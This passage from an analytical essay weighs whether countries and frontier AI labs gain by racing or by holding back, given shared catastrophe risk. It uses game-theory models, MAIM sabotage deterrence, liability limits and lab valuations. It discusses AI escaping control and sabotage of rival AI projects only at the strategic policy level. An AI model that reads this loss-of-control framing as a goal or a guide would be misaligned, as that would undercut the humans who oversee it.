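It also makes the rival a better place to spend money. If the first developer has a 10% risk and helps its rival cut its risk from 50% to 40%, the total risk falls from 55% to 46%. That 9-point reduction is almost twice the 5 points the first developer would achieve by eliminating its own risk. An American government that wanted the most safety for its money might therefore do better to give its best alignment methods to Chinese labs than to use them only at home, as long as the methods didn't also make Chinese AI much more powerful.

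### When the risks are linked

The two risks are probably correlated. The developers use similar techniques, so if one can't control its AI, the other may well have the same problem.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that alignment is hard. If it is hard, each of the two developers has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and if it is easy, neither will. Each developer still has a 10% risk overall, but the total is 15% instead of the 19% it would be if the risks were independent. If one developer stops, the total falls by 5 points instead of 9. In the extreme case where both systems would fail in exactly the same circumstances, the total would be 10% whether one developer went ahead or both did. Restraint by one would then achieve nothing, which would make restraint a true weakest-link good.

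Shared causes make alignment research look better by comparison. If both developers would fail for the same reason, one discovery might fix both systems.

When one developer stops, its rival's behavior can also change. If one of two developers at 10% stops and the other feels able to take more care, the rival's risk might fall to 8%, and the total would drop by 11 points. But if the rival takes over the first developer's chips, staff and customers, its risk might rise. Stopping would increase the total risk if the rival's risk went above 19%, the total before anyone stopped. This is a bigger concern for a lab that rents its computing power than for a government that can pause every lab in the country.

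Finally, the formula assumes that both developers finish. If the first to finish could safely stop the other, a careful developer might reduce the risk by winning, which is one of the main arguments for racing.

### Forcing others to be careful

The United States might also try to supply restraint by imposing it on a rival. In the two-developer example with a rival at 50%, stopping the rival completely would lower the total risk from 55% to 10%. That reduction is nine times what a government would get from stopping its own program, so it might prefer to stop the rival.

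Chip export controls, the mildest version, let a country that controls key parts of the supply chain limit a rival's computing power without the rival's consent. But they have not kept China far behind, partly because of smuggled chips and more efficient methods. They also slow a rival without making it more careful, and a lab short of chips may be less willing to use them for safety tests.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, goes much further. It combines controls on chips and other dangerous capabilities with a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence that could dominate it or escape control. It would sabotage the project first, and because both sides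 know this, neither would try.

The sabotage would start with covert interference in training runs and could escalate to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that frontier AI is an easy target because it needs enormous data centers that are hard to hide underground, most labs have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Their main example of a project that would justify sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement.

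If this worked, one country could supply a weakest-link good by threatening the weakest link. There are serious doubts about whether it would.

### Escalation and detection

Sabotage may only delay a project. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that a lab could restart a damaged training run from an earlier copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides without stopping either.

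A country that wanted to do more than delay its rival would have to threaten something worse. Mazarr argues that neither power could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if labs become very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only missile strikes will be left.

Suppose an attack would lower the rival's risk from 50% to 40%, and so the total risk from 55% to 46%. That gain would disappear if the attack also had a 1 in 6 chance of starting a war as deadly as the AI catastrophe.

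A rival might not give in to a threat of sabotage. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argued that stopping an AI program leaves a country about as badly off as having it sabotaged, so the country might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a determined rival, because protecting a project from sabotage takes money and time. They also think that the race to superintelligence itself creates the danger of war, and that clear warnings and gradual steps would reduce that danger. That is plausible if the alternative is a surprise attack by a frightened government, but less so if governments would otherwise have left each other's data centers alone.

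All of this depends on knowing what the rival is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how the United States could see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. The United States could also miss a real bid that relied on a better algorithm, just as it apparently failed to foresee the success of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025.

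Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if dangerous projects are rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance that China has one, and that American spies would detect it 90% of the time but would also raise a false alarm 10% of the time when there is none. In 1,000 such situations, they would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so a government that attacked at every alarm would be wrong about two times in three.

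Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and Khoja want them, but MIRI points out a circular problem. A country needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, and would get them only if the threat had already worked. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need a precise line, since American generals have threatened a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying exactly what would count. But an attack that takes down the power grid is obvious, while the automation of AI research may be gradual. MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. Those are easier to monitor, but a ban at that stage would delay more of AI's benefits.

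### Whether the enforcer restrains itself

Stopping a rival does not reduce the risk from the enforcer's own AI. In the example, the United States would still have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe after it had stopped China. Without a competitor, it might slow down and reduce that risk. But if it sped up and let its own risk rise to 50%, the total would be barely lower than the original 55%.

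Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, writes that the US government consciously decided not to regulate AI. In its March 2026 proposals, the White House told Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI and said state laws should not contradict a national strategy of "global AI dominance". A government with that goal may find it much easier to support limits on Chinese AI than on American AI.

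If China expected the United States to use superintelligence to dominate it, stopping its own program would look like surrender, and it would have a strong reason to hide the work or sabotage American labs in return. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this, so under their proposal each country's projects would stay exposed to sabotage by the other. The United States would therefore have to limit its own AI as well.

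But the United States would then not be supplying the restraint alone, because part of it would come from China's ability to attack American data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja say basic versions of MAIM need no new treaty but the more stable ones include verification and enforcement. The safest form of compulsion would therefore require the two countries to admit each other's inspectors.

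## How the prize for winning competes with the fear of shared ruin

A government that slows its own AI program to lower the risk also lowers its chance of reaching advanced AI before its rival. This sacrifice is the R in the expanded version of Olson's test.

Donald Trump, the current American president, puts a high value on the prize. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a September statement in which he said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Someone who believes this can still fear extinction, so the question is how much extra risk the prize would justify.

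### A cut-off for racing

Let the prize be how much better off a country is if it wins than if its rival wins. As a first approximation, the country gains by speeding up when

extra chance of winning × prize > extra chance of catastrophe × loss.

Suppose winning is worth 100 to a country, a catastrophe would be a loss of 1,000, and racing raises the country's chance of winning from 50% to 80%. Racing then adds 30 to the expected value of the prize. Each percentage point of added catastrophe risk reduces the country's expected payoff by 10, so it races if doing so adds less than 3 percentage points of risk.

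The limit depends heavily on how bad defeat seems. If a government thinks defeat would be as bad as extinction, the prize rises to 1,000 and the limit to 30 points. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes such a case. The United States thinks it has a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it builds. If it thought dominance only a tenth as bad, and trusted China to keep control of the system, the Chinese threat would equal a 2% risk of extinction, and the United States should hold off.

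Some governments might see defeat that way. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes the fear that one country will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", which would let it get its way indefinitely in every area of power. A rival might expect the winner to end its existence as an independent state, and might even risk nuclear war to prevent that.

A purely commercial prize would justify much less risk. At $10 million per American life, one extra percentage point of extinction risk costs the United States $34 trillion. If racing adds 30 percentage points to its chance of winning, the prize must be worth more than $113 trillion to justify that extra risk. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites estimates that AI could be worth as much as $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide. Even at the higher figure, the winner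 would have to capture all of that value for more than four years to justify the risk.

Politics can push the limit up again. If leaders count victory in full but give the catastrophe half the weight it deserves, the limit in the first example doubles from 3 points to 6. At a weight of 7%, the crude estimate from American spending on disaster preparedness, the limit would exceed 40 points. This seems a serious danger, because a president can't point to a prevented extinction as they could to a victory over China.

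### What changes when the rival can race too

The cut-off treats the rival's behavior as fixed. Abraham and colleagues, who work at RAND, model two countries that choose at the same time. Each can develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace people at most economic and military tasks, at a baseline pace or faster by giving up some safety work. Exactly one of them will build it. That country gets A, and the other gets a smaller amount, B. At equal speed, each has a 50% chance of building it, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the greater danger.

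Accelerating against a rival that keeps to the baseline pays if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

This is the racing cut-off in different symbols. If A is 110, B is 10 and x is 20%, the left side is 30, as in the earlier example. With a loss of 1,000, c is 20 if acceleration adds 2 percentage points of risk and 50 if it adds 5.

| Choices | Payoffs if acceleration adds 2 points of risk | Payoffs if it adds 5 points |
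|---|---|---|
| Both keep the baseline pace | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 70 for the faster country, 10 for the slower | 40 for the faster, −20 for the slower |
| Both accelerate | 40 each | 10 each |

With 2 points of added risk, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so they end up with 40 each when they could have had 60. With 5 points, each does better by matching the other. If the other holds back, a country gets 60 by holding back too and 40 by racing. If the other races, it gets 10 by racing too and −20 by holding back. This is a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable.

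In this model, a country that is sure its rival will race does better by racing too, however large the risk of catastrophe. If acceleration added 50 points of risk, holding back would give −470 and racing −440. The gap is still 30 because the rival's acceleration already imposes the whole cost on both countries. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that strategies would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. In the example, a country would hold back while its rival raced if its own acceleration added more than 3 points to the risk its rival had already created.

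A country that isn't sure what its rival will do has more reason to hold back. It always gains 30 by racing, but loses c only if the rival would have held back. So holding back is better if the chance that the rival does the same exceeds 30/c. That chance must be above 60% if racing adds 5 points of risk, but only above 10% if it adds 30 points.

Abraham and colleagues recommend verification for this reason. It lets each country show that it is keeping to the slower pace, which makes the other more willing to do the same. But verification can't remove the temptation to race when racing adds only 2 points of risk, because a country would then accelerate even if its rival were certain to hold back.

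They also consider a longer game, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round and both countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. With 2 points of added risk, a country gains 10 by racing alone. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a country has to earn only about 1.1 more per round from ordinary AI at the slower pace than by racing alone to outweigh that gain. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 10 more. Restraint should therefore be easier to arrange while AGI still looks distant, but it may still be hard because the faster developer often earns more from ordinary AI too.

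In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled teams that could skimp on safety to finish first. They found that the danger generally rose with the number of teams, the enmity between them and, more surprisingly, how much they knew about each other's capabilities. They assumed that a rival's victory could be no worse than a disaster.

### When the fear of ruin cancels out

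*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* considers a later stage, when the race is under way and each country expects the other to deploy its AI. Let V be the value of the AI, π the chance that it is safe, D the loss each country suffers in a catastrophe, I the cost of deploying first, and S the share of the benefit that the second country to deploy gets.

The first country, or leader, expects

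(1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I,

and the follower expects

S × π × V − (1 − π) × D.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the advantage of leading:

(1 − 2S) × π × V − I.

The cost of the catastrophe has disappeared, because both countries suffer it whoever deploys the system.

Suppose V is 100, D is 1,000, π is 90%, I is 1 and the follower gets nothing. The leader expects −11 and the follower −100, so each country would rather lead, even at an expected loss. If D doubles to 2,000, the leader expects −111 and the follower −200, so leading is still better by 89.

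The paper's "suicide region" is the range of prizes for which a country deploys to beat its rival even though its own expected payoff is negative. In the example, the range runs from about 1.1 to 112. Doubling the loss from a catastrophe raises the upper end to 223 but leaves the lower end unchanged, so countries deploy at an expected loss over a wider range of prizes and are not deterred. For the same reason, the paper predicts that a smaller AI disaster would not slow the race unless it led to new rules that changed the payoffs.

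A country's confidence in its own safety work makes this worse. If the United States thinks its system is 90% likely to be safe and China's only 85%, its expected loss from following is 150 instead of 100. It would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing, to keep China from doing so. The paper calls the extra 50 a "saviour premium". China could reason the same way about the United States, though they can't both be right.

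The paper suggests sharing the benefits with the follower. An equal split removes the reason to lead, but a less generous one may do little to prevent deployment. In the example, giving the follower 40% raises the smallest prize that triggers deployment only from 1.1 to 5.6.

The cancellation is correct given its assumptions, but the comparison leaves out the case in which neither country deploys. Both would then get zero, which is better than −11. The follower gets −100 only because its rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous system. The RAND model gives the same result when the rival is certain to race.

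The result also holds only if waiting leaves the risk exactly as it was. If waiting changes the risk even slightly, the size of the catastrophe matters again. Suppose China feels less hurried when the United States waits, and its system becomes 95% likely to be safe. If a catastrophe is a loss of 1,000, following gives −50 and leading gives −11, so the United States should still lead. If the loss is 2,000, following gives −100 and leading gives −111, so it should wait.

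### When a country pauses even if its rival races

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, one country's restraint does lower the total risk. The result depends on four variables: how far ahead one country is, how much of the benefit goes only to the winner, how bad a loss of control would be, and how uncertain the technology is. A country that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, while one that pauses gives up speed but avoids that risk if it still wins.

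Suppose the countries are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and technological uncertainty is low. If both race, each has a 50% chance of winning, and the total risk is 15%. If one pauses, its chance of winning falls to 18.2%. The total risk falls to 12.3%, because the dangerous system comes first only 81.8% of the time.

The pausing country also gives up some chance of a safe victory. By racing it would have had 85% of 50%, or 42.5%, and it now has 18.2%. It has lost 24.3 points of that chance to remove 2.7 points of risk. Let K be the loss from a catastrophe divided by the value of winning. Pausing alone is worthwhile if

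K > (0.425 − 0.182) / (0.15 × 0.182) ≈ 8.9.

This threshold is another form of Olson's condition for a privileged group. In the expanded test, p is 15%, e is 18.2%, and R is 0.243 of the prize. With the earlier prize of 100 and loss of 1,000, K is 10, so a country would pause alone.

Different values of K lead to what Roussel and colleagues describe as four strategic worlds:

- In "Preemption", both countries race. When they are level, this happens if K is below about 1.6.
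- In "Trust", each country pauses if it expects the other to, but races if it expects the other to race. This covers values between 1.6 and 8.9.
- In "Safe Harmony", both pause whatever the other does, which requires a value above 8.9.
- In "Subversion", the leader pauses while the weaker country races. It occurs only if the leader would win more than about 79% of the time when both make the same choice.

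A leader with a 90% chance of winning pauses alone as soon as a catastrophe seems about as bad as victory seems good. The weaker country keeps racing until K reaches 3.7, because its chance of winning is small and it has little to lose by taking risks.

If the United States were level with China and put the loss from a catastrophe at $3.4 quadrillion, it should pause alone unless winning was worth more than about $380 trillion, or 12 years of its GDP. If people would pay only a tenth as much per percentage point when the change in risk is this large, the threshold falls to $38 trillion. The model also leaves out the people who would die of disease during a pause.

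The threshold of 8.9 depends heavily on the formula's fourth variable, which nobody can measure. Roussel and colleagues describe this variable as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but it mostly determines how much speed helps a country win. Doubling it lowers the threshold to 2.2, because a pausing country would then still win about a third of the time. Halving it raises the threshold to 53.

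The 15% assumption is also awkward because it sets both the danger of racing and the speed that a pause gives up. Lowering it to 5% reduces the threshold from 8.9 to 5.2, making a safer race easier to quit unilaterally. This seems odd, but it follows from the model's assumption that a pause also gives up less speed when the race is safer.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would move them toward a pause. The government actions they list, such as the Bletchley summit and the first AI safety institutes, date from 2023 and 2024. Those actions are weak evidence about the current American government, which pursues AI dominance.

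### Why the models disagree

The models differ most in what happens to the total risk when one country holds back and the other races.

| Model | Effect of one country's restraint on total risk | Can fear of catastrophe justify restraint against a racing rival? |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | None | No |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | None | No |
| Roussel and colleagues | Falls from 15% to 12.3% if the countries are level | Yes, if the loss is more than 8.9 times the prize |

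In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country's pause reduces risk because the country can still win. This assumption makes sense for a leader that slows down to do more safety work, but not for one that stops completely. If a pausing country had no chance of winning, its pause would remove no risk, and the threshold would be infinite.

Their model could also understate the benefit of restraint. It assumes that the race ends when one country wins, so the loser never builds a dangerous system. If both countries could cause a catastrophe, as in the two-developer calculation, a country that holds back removes the danger its own AI would pose, even if the other finishes first.

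The assumption that restraint has no effect therefore seems too strong. A United States seven or eight months ahead could probably spend a month or two on extra safety work and still finish first. Suppose this delay lowered its chance of winning by 3 percentage points. With a prize of 100 and a loss of 1,000, the delay would be worthwhile if it removed more than 0.3 points of risk. A complete halt might lower its chance of winning by 30 points, so it would have to remove more than 3 points of risk, which is much harder if China carries on.

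None of the three models includes the intermediate choice of doing more safety work without a full pause. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding it, and suspect that it might be rational under very specific circumstances.

### How much winning is worth

A smaller prize makes restraint easier to justify in all three models. If the prize in the first example is worth 20 instead of 100, the country stops racing once speed adds 0.6 points of risk.

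*Against racing to AGI* gives several reasons to expect a smaller prize. AI may improve in small steps, so being one step ahead wouldn't let a country dominate its rival. It might need to be 15 steps ahead, and the rival could prevent this by copying or stealing its models or sabotaging its data centers. People generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can resist the most capable states. Military strength may also depend on making large numbers of weapons such as drones, which takes time even with better software.

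Nuclear weapons may limit the prize further. Katzke and Futerman point out that a decisive military advantage would have to undermine a rival's ability to retaliate. Some analysts worry that AI could find submarines and mobile missiles or build a near-perfect missile defense. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat even methods devised by a superintelligence. But a government that wrongly expected a successful first strike might still race, or launch its missiles early in a crisis.

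The main reply is that AI may soon improve itself so quickly that a lead of a few months could become enormous. This could make the prize much larger, but it would probably increase the danger too. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage requires an extremely rapid leap in capability, because rivals could catch up or intervene during a gradual one. A rapid leap would also leave the least time to learn how to control the system. Someone who assumes such a leap to justify a prize of 1,000 should therefore also count its risk, which might exceed the 30-point limit.

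Racing may also increase the chance of war, because a rival might attack American data centers to stop a superintelligence project. Suppose such a war would cause a loss of 300 and racing makes it 5 percentage points more likely. The expected loss of 15 cancels half of the 30 the country hoped to gain from speed, so the most added extinction risk it would accept falls from 3 percentage points to 1.5.

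Katzke and Futerman add that the few people who controlled a superintelligence could also overpower the rest of their own country. An American government that wanted to defend democracy might therefore value winning less.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

People who favor racing often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back but will race if it expects the other to. Abraham et al. and Roussel et al. find that it can be either, depending on the numbers used.

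With a prize of 100 and a loss of 1,000, the dividing line is 3 percentage points of added risk. Someone who thinks racing adds 1 point will see a prisoner's dilemma, and someone who thinks it adds 5 will see a problem of trust. On these numbers, a 1% risk would still leave each country wanting to race, even though it is not negligible. This contradicts Katzke and Futerman's claim that a non-negligible probability of war, loss of control or political breakdown is enough for both countries to prefer restraint.

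Their case is stronger when both countries could refrain from building superintelligence. In the RAND model someone always builds AGI, so one country comes second even if both go slowly. If nobody builds it, neither country loses, so one that wants to win only to avoid domination by the other has little to gain from racing, and even a small risk of catastrophe might be enough to stop it. A country that wants to dominate others would still be tempted to race.

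*Against racing to AGI* reaches a similar position with a set of payoffs. In the version that favors racing, a country gets 3 if both countries hold back, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. The paper then lowers the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of the added dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because a decisive advantage is less likely than people think. A country now gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but it still does better by racing if its rival races, getting 1 instead of 0. The numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes. The paper takes no position on what to do if the rival is certain to race.

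It argues instead that such certainty is unrealistic. In July 2025 it found little sign that China was racing to AGI, and in October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still wrote that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that is right, models that assume a racing rival may be too pessimistic. By racing, the United States could also create the competitor it set out to defeat.

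If American restraint makes Chinese restraint more likely, the United States may do better by holding back than by racing. Suppose racing adds 10 points of risk in the RAND example, and the United States puts the chance that China holds back at 20%. If nothing the United States does affects that chance, its expected payoff is −34 from racing and −44 from restraint, so it races. But if American restraint would raise the chance to 50%, the expected payoff from restraint rises to −5, and holding back becomes the better choice. Restraint can have this effect only if China can see that the United States has slowed down.

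## Whether a frontier lab's stake is large enough

A frontier lab that slows down gives up part of the race prize, just as a country does, but it has much less to lose in a catastrophe. By the standard measure, extinction would cost the United States $3.4 quadrillion, while a company, considered only as a company, would lose only what it is worth.

### The most a company can lose

Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). OpenAI's latest target for a private valuation was $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

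If Anthropic's AI killed everyone, the company's owners would lose at most $1.75 trillion as owners. That is about 0.05% of the value of all American lives, or $213 for each person on Earth. Even Apple's market value of $5.1 trillion is only 0.15% of the American figure.

A company that considered only its own value should give up 1% of that value if doing so lowered the risk of extinction by more than about one percentage point. The $100 billion safety program would cost almost 6% of Anthropic's value, so it would have to lower the risk by nearly 6 points for Anthropic to break even. If it lowered the risk by 0.1 points, Anthropic would get $1.75 billion of benefit for its $100 billion. The United States would break even if the program lowered the risk by 1 in 34,000.

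Shareholders have more at stake than the company does. Many own shares in hundreds of other firms, which extinction would also destroy, and they would die too. But each one owns a small part of the lab and has little influence over it, so shareholders also have a free-riding problem among themselves.

### Disasters that would bankrupt the company

A company also has too little to lose from disasters smaller than extinction. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested but do not have to pay the company's debts themselves. The company can pay victims only until its assets run out.

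In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. At $10 million per life, the harm is $10 trillion. Anthropic's whole market value would cover about 175,000 deaths, but its share price would probably collapse after such a disaster, leaving mainly cash. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), enough to cover about 13,000 deaths.

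A safeguard that cut the deaths in this disaster from a million to 500,000 would be worth $5 trillion to society but nothing to the company, which would go bankrupt either way. The legal scholar Steven Shavell's work on this "judgment-proof problem" shows that a firm disregards any liability beyond its assets. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies his work to AI companies.

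Insurance could raise the limit, but perhaps not by enough. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Nobody could sue after an extinction, so Weil wants courts to punish near misses. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) gives the example of an AI system that tricks 100 people into a dangerous drug trial, causing each of them $100,000 of harm. If the jury decides that using this system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm from that risk is $2 billion. The company would pay for that risk through an additional $20 million in punitive damages to each victim.

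Punitive damages for near misses work only if near misses are common. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms 1,000 times larger than the most a company could pay or insure. Covering the American deaths in an extinction would take about 1,900 near misses for a company worth $1.75 trillion. American courts also usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards 200 times the victim's loss.

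Even if Weil's proposal became law, it would mainly make labs more careful with their own systems. Weil concedes that liability doesn't solve the underfunding of safety research.

### When founders' own lives count

A lab's founders and staff would die in an extinction along with everyone else, but counting their lives adds little to the company's stake. At $10 million per life, a lab with 5,000 employees would add $50 billion, about 3% of Anthropic's market value.

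Fear of death could influence a lab's choices much more if the people who feel it also make the decisions. Suppose a founder owns $20 billion of shares, and a long pause would halve the company's value but lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. This is a terrible trade for the company, which would need the risk to fall by about 50 points to justify losing half its value. But the founder would still have $10 billion, more than anyone can easily spend, and might gladly give up the other $10 billion for a slightly better chance of staying alive.

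Anthropic's founders will have unusually strong control over it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, a company owned by its seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can choose a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance profit against its mission and the interests of people it affects. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely, since they can overrule the trust with the employees' support.

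A founder who controls the votes still needs money. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the commitments equal almost 12 years of revenue. A lab that stopped improving its models could keep selling its existing ones for a while, but it would still owe the money after its customers left.

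The founders must also believe in the danger. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) lists overconfidence among the biases of a young industry full of venture-backed startups. People who think AI will probably kill everyone are presumably less likely to start an AI company than people who think they can manage the danger. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which would benefit if labs had to buy more insurance, but the point about founders doesn't depend on that.

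Self-interest can even favor building advanced AI quickly. A founder who accepts Nick Bostrom's argument that superintelligence could lengthen lives may fear dying of old age before it arrives. That fear is a reason to want it soon, though a rival's AI would serve the founder just as well.

The founders' fear has not led Anthropic to promise unilateral restraint. The company disclosed in its prospectus that it might cause a catastrophe, but Mowshowitz concludes from the same document that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

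### Three labs and one prize

The economist Li Gan (2026) models why a lab might refuse to slow down even though a catastrophe would destroy it, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three labs pass through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research before the most dangerous systems arrive.

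A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys them all. If they survive, each keeps a business worth B, and one also wins a commercial prize worth 3B. A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize over a rival by 2.5 but does not guarantee it.

Gan calculates how much a month's delay has to reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. The unit is cumulative hazard, H, which gives the probability of catastrophe as

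P = 1 − e^(−H).

For small risks the two are almost the same, so a hazard of 1% means a probability of about 1%.

Under a common rule, all three labs slow down together, so none falls behind. A month's delay then reduces the value of the future to them by only 0.25%, through discounting. They accept the delay if it lowers the hazard by more than 0.25%.

A lab in a race loses another 2.5% of its expected value from a month's delay because its chance of winning falls, which brings its total loss to 2.75%. If it slows alone, it reduces only its own third of the hazard. A lab would therefore delay voluntarily only if a month's delay by every lab would remove about 8.3% of the hazard, three times the lab's 2.75% loss. At racing speed, that would lower the probability of catastrophe by about two percentage points.

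Gan divides the 8.3% into 0.25 percentage points for discounting, 0.50 for the hazard that each lab imposes on the other two, and 7.5 for the contest. The table shows the effect of removing the hazard component, the contest component, or both.

| Situation | Hazard cut needed for a month's delay | Share of compute spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
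| The contest remains, but each lab counts all the hazard it causes | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| No contest, but each lab ignores the hazard to others | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

The takeoff period lasts 18 months in the race and 69 months under the common rule. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between the two probabilities. If labs first count all the hazard they cause, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because ignoring the harm to others triples the effect of every private gain from speed, including the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

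These inputs are illustrative. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability. The 7.5 is therefore how much the contest must contribute for labs to race that fast despite a 75% risk, not a measurement of how competitive AI companies are. When Gan starts from a 25% risk instead, a racing lab accepts a month's delay for a 1.7% cut in the hazard, and the contest's average share falls to 44%.

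### What happens when one lab slows alone

Gan also calculates the effect of one lab cutting its capability research to 0.06%, the level a common rule would set. Its rivals cut theirs too, but only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule would bring. If the lab cuts its research to 10% instead, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if every lab does the same.

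A reduction of 18 percentage points is enormous by the standards of every earlier example. At $10 million per life, it would be worth more than $600 trillion to Americans. The lab would still lose by it. In Gan's model, a lab's expected payoff is

chance of survival × discount for delay × (B + chance of winning × prize).

If B is 1 and the prize is 3, a racing lab's payoff is 0.25 × 0.96 × (1 + 1), or about 0.48. A lab that slows down raises its chance of survival to 43%, but it finishes about four years behind its rivals and has only about a 1% chance of the prize. Its payoff is 0.43 × 0.84 × 1.04, or about 0.38, a fifth lower than if it had raced.

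So the lab fails Olson's test, but not by a wide margin. Gan assumes that surviving without the prize is worth a third of the prize. If it were worth more than about 60%, the lab would do better by slowing down. A founder who would rather come second and live could easily value survival that highly, but a fund manager who owns the shares for their return probably would not.

This result depends on a 75% risk. At a lower risk, restraint can't improve the lab's chance of survival nearly as much. Gan also fixes the number of rivals at two. With more labs in the race, each has a smaller chance of making the industry safe by itself, and in most of Gan's cases the others race harder.

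### When shared ruin slows both firms

In Gan's model, labs choose a speed once and keep it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time and respond to each other. It assumes that a disaster costs a firm only its future profits, so any restraint comes from the profit motive rather than concern for human life. This makes it the best formal case that the threat of shared ruin can restrain ordinary companies.

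Each firm can develop at any speed from zero to one. The safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a steady speed, g, between zero and one. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, both face the same risk of disaster, and that risk may grow as the gap widens. A firm's profits rise at a rate α as its own capability grows and fall at a smaller rate β as its rival's grows.

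Suppose g is 0.5, so safety advances half as fast as the firms can, and the risk of disaster above the safety threshold is constant. Suppose also that a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profits by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow by 10% a year. If both stay level with the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, each firm's profits grow by 5%.

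If that risk is below 5% a year, the extra growth is worth more than the danger. Each firm prefers a race even to a world where both hold back, and a firm can always start one, so only racing is stable. In general, this happens when the risk is below

(1 − g) × (α − β).

Between 5% and 10%, both firms would rather pace together than race together. But a firm that slows to half speed while its rival keeps racing loses half of its 20% growth, and those 10 percentage points are more than the danger it avoids. Each firm therefore does best by matching the other, so they can end up either both racing or both pacing.

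Above 10%, or (1 − g) × α in general, a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down even if its rival always races, because avoiding the danger while the rival catches up is worth more than the profit it gives up. Always racing is then no longer stable, and pacing is the only stable strategy left.

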